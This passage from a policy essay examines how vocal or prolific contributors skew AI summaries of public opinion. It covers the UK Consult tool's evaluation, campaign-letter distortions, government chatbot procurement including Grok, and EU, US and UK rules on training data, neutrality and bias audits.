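Here w is the weight the reader gives the chatbot, from 0 to 1. Someone who had guessed 50% should give it a weight of only 1/8, which brings the estimate to exactly 52%. Complete trust would increase their error from 2 points to 14. Someone who had guessed 30% should give it a weight of about 0.6, and even complete trust would cut their error from 22 points to 14. If the chatbot fetched a good poll and reported 52%, both readers should simply believe it.

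Real readers can't calculate these weights, because they don't know the true figure. They could judge the chatbot's figure better if they knew where it came from. A label such as "Based on 450 comments by 100 people, ten of whom wrote 360 of them" would give them a specific reason to doubt the 66%, without casting doubt on everything else the chatbot says. Researchers could test such a label the way Govers and colleagues tested percentages, by asking readers afterwards what share of the public they think supports the policy.

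## Government use and the rules on data and neutrality

Governments have begun to use AI to read public comments, so a label showing how many people wrote a set of comments would help officials as well as ordinary readers. British departments hold around 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone can comment on a proposal before the government decides, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Both figures come from *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, a tool for sorting the responses.

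Consult looks for common themes in the answers to each question, and officials edit the list of themes. A language model then assigns one or more of them to each answer, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in two hours, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*.

The Incubator tested the sorting on a 17-question consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers looked at each answer alongside the themes Consult had chosen for it and changed any themes that seemed wrong. The Incubator measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes that Consult found and the share of Consult's themes that were correct. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult chooses only A, the shares are 50% and 100%, and the F1 score is 0.67.

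| Comparison | Answers reviewed | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer and another | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. This comparison favors Consult because every reviewer started from its themes. If two reviewers each independently change 27% of the answers, they will both leave only 53% unchanged (0.73 × 0.73). They will therefore tend to differ more from each other than from the original, whether or not the original was right. Officials also revised the lists of themes between the two rounds, and half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less. In a fairer test, people would sort the answers without seeing Consult's choices.

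But the reviewers' changes hardly affected the ranking of the common themes, which the Incubator considers more important for policy than exact counts. Of 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of the answers to a question, only four moved by more than two places.

Consult did somewhat worse in its first live test, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures described in *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Its F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The UK government then announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without having officials review each response, though they would still check the themes and the sorting through the dashboard.

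### How a letter campaign changes the count

Officials can't learn what the public thinks from even perfectly sorted responses, because people choose whether to respond. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults is considering closing a street to cars. The plan has 6,000 supporters and 4,000 opponents, but the opponents care more, so 5% of them respond compared with 1% of supporters. The council receives 200 responses against the plan and 60 in favour.

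A campaign group then circulates a letter warning that the closure will delay ambulances, and 300 more opponents send it in. Only 20 of the other responses mention ambulances.

| Method of counting | Opposed to the plan | Mention ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in the town | 40% | Unknown |
| Responses without the campaign letters | 77% | 8% |
| All responses | 89% | 57% |
| All responses, with the identical letters counted once | 77% | 8% |

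Opponents are more likely to respond, so a summary that reports the number of responses makes their view look like the town's. The campaign also turns a minor theme into the most common one. A dashboard showing that 57% of responses mention ambulances would be accurate, but an official could easily mistake ambulances for the town's main worry.

Counting identical letters once removes almost all of the campaign's effect, but it treats 300 real residents as one person. It also fails if the group has a chatbot write 300 differently worded letters, since a tool like Consult would correctly assign them all to the same theme.

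A campaign can also hide smaller concerns. If 15 people mention wheelchair access, they make up 6% of the 260 individual responses but less than 3% of all 560. The theme would fall below the 5% threshold in the Incubator's test of theme order, so the test would miss even a bad undercount by the tool.

The Incubator sensibly analysed responses from a real campaign separately. A third-party website had gathered answers to questions about Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit. In the first round of checks, reviewers agreed much less about these answers than about the main ones, with an F1 score of about 0.48, and Consult's scores against the reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42. In the second round, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator does not explain the increase, though a revised list of themes might account for it. If officials also report the campaign separately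 in their published summary, readers can see how many people sent the campaign letter and what everyone else wrote.

One response to a consultation can be worth more than 300 letters if it points out something officials had missed, because consultations are not supposed to be polls. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* describes a second British tool, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute. It looks for the main themes and also for rare ones, which its developers call "golden insights". Highways Magazine reports that the tool, working alone, found about 75% of the themes that people had identified. In live pilots, its first list contained 90% of the themes that people later approved. The 90% figure is easier to achieve because officials who start from the tool's list may not think of themes it left out.

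Checks for demographic bias have a similar limitation. In the Incubator's comparison, reviewers judged that the listed themes failed to cover 4.41% of answers from respondents who reported a disability and 4.39% of answers from those who did not. This is good evidence that Consult treated the two groups' responses alike, but it doesn't show whether the disabled people who responded think like those who did not respond. To find that out, the department would have to survey a random sample of claimants, because simulated respondents would be a poor substitute.

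American agencies must consider the substance of public comments on proposed rules, but they don't have to follow the majority. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether internet providers should have to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. A program that only counted how often each theme appeared would have given that student more weight than all the genuine commenters combined.

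### Official chatbots and the purchase of Grok

Governments also use chatbots to answer questions from the public and to help their staff. They can limit the influence of vocal users by controlling what a chatbot looks up. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, answers from the government's web pages, so it doesn't retrieve forum posts. Those posts could still affect, through training, the general model that writes the answers, but they are unlikely to skew an answer to a factual question such as how to renew a passport.

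Grok is a much riskier case. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in replies to users on X. xAI said an update to code outside the model had made Grok prone to echoing the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones, and removed the code. By this account, vocal users affected Grok's answers through live posts, without any change to the model's training.

The same month, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for other AI companies. In August, advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to bar agencies from using Grok, arguing that its record was incompatible with the administration's own requirements for accuracy and neutrality. In September, the General Services Administration, which negotiates prices for federal agencies, made a deal that let any agency use Grok for 42 cents over 18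 months.

If xAI's explanation is right, an agency could avoid a repeat of the July episode by using Grok without access to live posts. That wouldn't answer the broader objection that a company whose testing missed such a fault may have missed others. Agencies need evidence from the developer or their own tests to judge whether it did, and the rules differ in how much evidence they require.

### What "sufficiently representative" means in European law

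Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring representative training text. Data for training and testing high-risk systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people the developer intends the system to be used on. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

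The amendments postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The stand-alone category covers AI in areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. A general chatbot is not high-risk just because officials use it, and a tool for sorting consultation responses does not obviously belong to any of these areas.

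Suppose a welfare agency wants a system to assess benefit claims, and the developer trains it partly on posts from a claimants' forum where ten of the 100 members wrote 80% of the posts. Article 10 requires the developer to consider where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure and represent, and which gaps matter. In doing so, a careful developer would realise that the posts mostly describe ten people's experiences.

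Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative" numerically or specify whether to count people or posts. A less careful developer might check only that the forum's members match claimants in age and sex. The article requires developers to look for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Giving more weight to people who write a lot does none of these things by itself. The article also doesn't specify how far a developer must examine the pretraining data of a general model bought from another company.

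The same standard could apply to raters. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces the Act's explanatory text, under which labels as well as data should be sufficiently representative. If 20 people supplied most of the judgements used to train a high-risk system, a regulator could reasonably ask whether those judgements represented other people's.

### Europe's public summaries of training data

Article 53 applies much more widely, to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open ones. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on August 2, 2025, but models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's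 *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The template asks about several of the routes by which vocal users' words reach a model, but in very different amounts of detail.

| Route | What a large developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Posts on websites it crawled | A description, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
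| Posts under a commercial licence | Whether it has such licences, and the type of data, such as text or images |
| Posts on its own platforms | Whether it used them, and from which services |
| Raters' judgements | A description in words |
| Posts fetched while answering | Nothing, unless the model also learns from them |

Google could apparently report its Reddit licence on the Commission's template by ticking "yes" and "text", without naming Reddit. The Commission reasons that the owners of licensed material already know about the agreement. That makes sense for copyright, the template's main concern, but the public learns less about a licensed forum than about a crawled one. The Commission also acknowledges that retrieved material can significantly influence answers, but leaves its disclosure voluntary because Article 53 refers only to training.

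Even a complete list of domains would not show how many people wrote the text. A forum where ten of 100 people wrote 360 of the 450 posts would have the same entry as one where 450 people each posted once. Readers also would not learn how much of the training data came from forums, since the template does not require the exact mix of sources. It requires only a broad range for the total amount of text, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

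Under the template, developers should describe the demographic characteristics of crawled content, and those of the whole training set if the information is relevant, readily available and practicable to provide. A developer could use these fields to say that most of its forum posts came from young men, but it doesn't have to measure this. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies assess the diversity of a model's data, but this will be difficult with so little information about the people who wrote it.

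Developers have been slow to provide even what the template requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They could assess only five documents, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 may not have been intended as a summary. They scored each on up to 242 points, covering how much it disclosed and how easily people could use the information.

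By August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of training content and believed that 20 models still lacked one. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly asks for domains. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the field for domain names instead lists categories such as legal resources and "community sites", so a reader can't tell which communities these are.

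The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later tally, counts 80 summaries and 46 models that have none. Most of the best-known commercial models received middling or poor grades.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

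These grades measure how well a document answers the template's questions, so a high grade doesn't show that the data is representative. Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed material, earned a B+ and an A partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data. With better compliance, readers would learn which websites a model's training data came from, but they wouldn't learn how unevenly authors contributed unless a new version of the template required information about authors.

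PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under California's training data law also gave only broad descriptions, in line with the law's requirement for a "high-level summary".

### Ideological neutrality in American purchasing

The US federal rules focus more on models' answers than on their training data. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be nonpartisan, and its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments"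 in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" probably excludes most of the skew that comes from vocal users. If a model leans left because left-leaning people wrote more of its training text, its developer may not have intended the lean. A developer that deliberately corrected it, for instance by giving each author equal weight, might have to explain why the correction was not itself an ideological judgement.

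The truth-seeking principle could cover some errors that the neutrality principle does not. If a chatbot counts posts and reports that 66% of the public supports a policy when the true figure is 52%, its answer is false whatever the developer intended. The truth-seeking principle would not help with a question such as whether taxes are too high, which has no factual answer to check against.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, sets out how agencies should apply the principles. Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a document describing the model, system or data. A seller can therefore meet the minimum by describing the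 model, without a separate document about its data.

Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests, the standing instructions given to the model, and details of any training that affects its accuracy. Neither list covers who wrote the training text or how much each person contributed. An agency could still ask about this as part of its questions on training, but the memorandum tells agencies to limit extra requests to what is directly relevant to the two principles and to avoid asking for sensitive technical data where practicable.

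The reporting system also creates a new group of vocal users. People who are angry about an answer are more likely to report it than people who find it fair, and an organised group could submit hundreds of complaints about one topic. The reports help find faults, but an agency that wants to know how often a model breaks the principles should test a random sample of the model's answers.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy, for example, brought the requirements into its own purchasing rules in May with its *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Under the memorandum, agencies should make the seller's compliance with its duties a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and it exempts national security systems,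 which may include some of the Defense Department's uses of Grok.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only to the extent practicable. The first criticism is especially serious for political bias, because results depend heavily on the test used. For example, OpenAI could not replicate the Washington Post's finding that its model gave mostly left-leaning arguments. An agency that sees only the seller's results can't know whether another reasonable test would produce a different result.

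### British guidance

Britain relies more on guidance and general equality law. The government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, gives departments ten principles, including lawful and ethical use, meaningful human control and openness. Departments also publish standard records of the algorithmic tools they use. DSIT's record *Consult*, for example, explains the tool's purpose and names the team responsible for it.

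The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. This gives departments a legal reason to check whether Consult works equally well for disabled people. How often someone writes is not a protected characteristic, so departments have no matching duty to check whether a tool favours people who respond to every consultation.

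None of these European, American or British rules expressly requires measuring how many people wrote a model's training text or how much each contributed. Article 10 could require it indirectly, if a few authors wrote so much of the data that it was unsuitable for a particular high-risk system. A developer could comply with the other rules without counting authors.

### Which standard should public systems meet?

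Anyone writing a rule about authors would first have to decide what a government's system should represent. The system could reflect the population's views, follow expert evidence, present the main views evenly, or do what the people affected by it decide. The town's plan to close a street is a useful test because residents might ask the council's chatbot several kinds of question about it.

If someone asks a council's chatbot whether residents support a plan, the answer should match the population, because a report of public opinion is accurate only if it is representative. A council serves people who never write to it as well as those who do, and officials can check a claim about public support against a survey. But the majority can be wrong about facts and unfair to a minority, so matching the population doesn't suit every question. If most residents believed that exhaust fumes were harmless,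 the chatbot shouldn't tell people that they are.

Whether the closure will reduce pollution is a question for expert evidence. People act on official information when they take medicine or claim benefits, so a popular mistake could harm them. Relying on experts becomes a problem when an answer moves from what will happen to what the council should do. Air quality specialists can estimate how much pollution will fall, but they have no special authority on whether cleaner air is worth a longer drive to work. Experts are also a small and unrepresentative group, which matters much more for their values than for their measurements.

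When someone asks whether the council should close the street, the natural choice is to present the main views evenly. A government that used its own chatbot to argue for its policies would have an unfair advantage over its opponents, especially before an election. But somebody has to decide which views are the main ones, and giving them equal space can make a fringe position look respectable. Google's model gave arguments for and against conquering territory for resources, and few people would want an official chatbot to do the same. Presenting views evenly works best for disputes about values in which each side has substantial support, and the answer can include poll figures to prevent a false impression of balance.

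The people affected may have the best claim to decide how the service works, such as when the chatbot should pass a disabled driver's question to staff. They know about problems that neither the majority nor the experts have encountered. But nearly everyone can claim to be affected. Shopkeepers, bus passengers and taxpayers all have an interest in the street, and the most vocal people in each group will be the easiest to find. Choosing a panel at random and limiting how much each member contributes can reduce the skew toward vocal people, but it doesn't settle who should be eligible.

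One chatbot may therefore need all four standards, depending on the question. The rules already mix them. Article 10 focuses on the people a system will affect, the American truth-seeking principle favours evidence, and ideological neutrality comes closest to treating competing views evenly. The two American principles can conflict when a factual question divides the parties. For example, accurately reporting the evidence on climate change will sound partisan to some users, but presenting both sides as equally well supported will be misleading.

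People also disagree about who should judge neutrality. Elected governments have a reasonable claim to set conditions for what they buy with public money. But officials may judge an answer's neutrality by whether they like it, and the executive order's title refers to only one side's supposed bias. Outside testers could reduce this risk by publishing their questions in advance and asking people from several parties to rate the answers.

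### Auditing authors without exposing them

Measuring whose views a text contains can intrude on its authors' privacy. A full check for political skew would require an auditor to link posts to their authors and find out or guess each author's politics. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions, along with health, religion and ethnic origin.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act made some bias audits easier. *Article 4a* allows developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. Previously, the Act allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change with the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of public services.

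The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose. No outside party may have access to the sensitive information, and the developer must delete it once the bias is corrected. These safeguards protect authors, but they would make it hard for an independent researcher to repeat the check. The permission covers only bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, so a developer couldn't safely rely on it to find out whether a chatbot's opinions resemble those of frequent posters. Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

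The rules on collecting posts are also changing. In July 2026, European data protection authorities opened a consultation on draft guidelines for web scraping by generative AI developers, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026).

The gap between posts and people depends on how unevenly people post and how closely their posting is correlated with their views. An auditor could avoid guessing anyone's politics by treating these two factors separately. A developer can measure the first from usernames alone. In the example of 100 people, the standard deviation of activity is 10.5 posts and the mean is 4.5, a ratio of 2.33. The developer could publish that number without naming anyone.

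A survey could supply the second part by asking a random sample of the platform's users how often they post and what they think, without linking their answers to their posts. Suppose it finds a correlation of 0.27, as in the version of the example with seven heavy posters at +3 and three at −3. Multiplying 2.33 by 0.27 gives 0.63, so the average view in the posts is about 0.63 standard deviations away from the average across people. The standard deviation of views is 1.34 points, so the gap is 0.84 points, which matches the full calculation.

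This would give only an estimate for real training data. People misjudge how often they post, and filters change which posts remain, so the survey's heavy posters may not be the people who supply most of the text. On a small forum, even a count of posts per author could identify the most frequent poster. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing figures only for large platforms, which are also the most likely to affect a model. They would still need to keep usernames long enough to count each author's posts, and then delete them.
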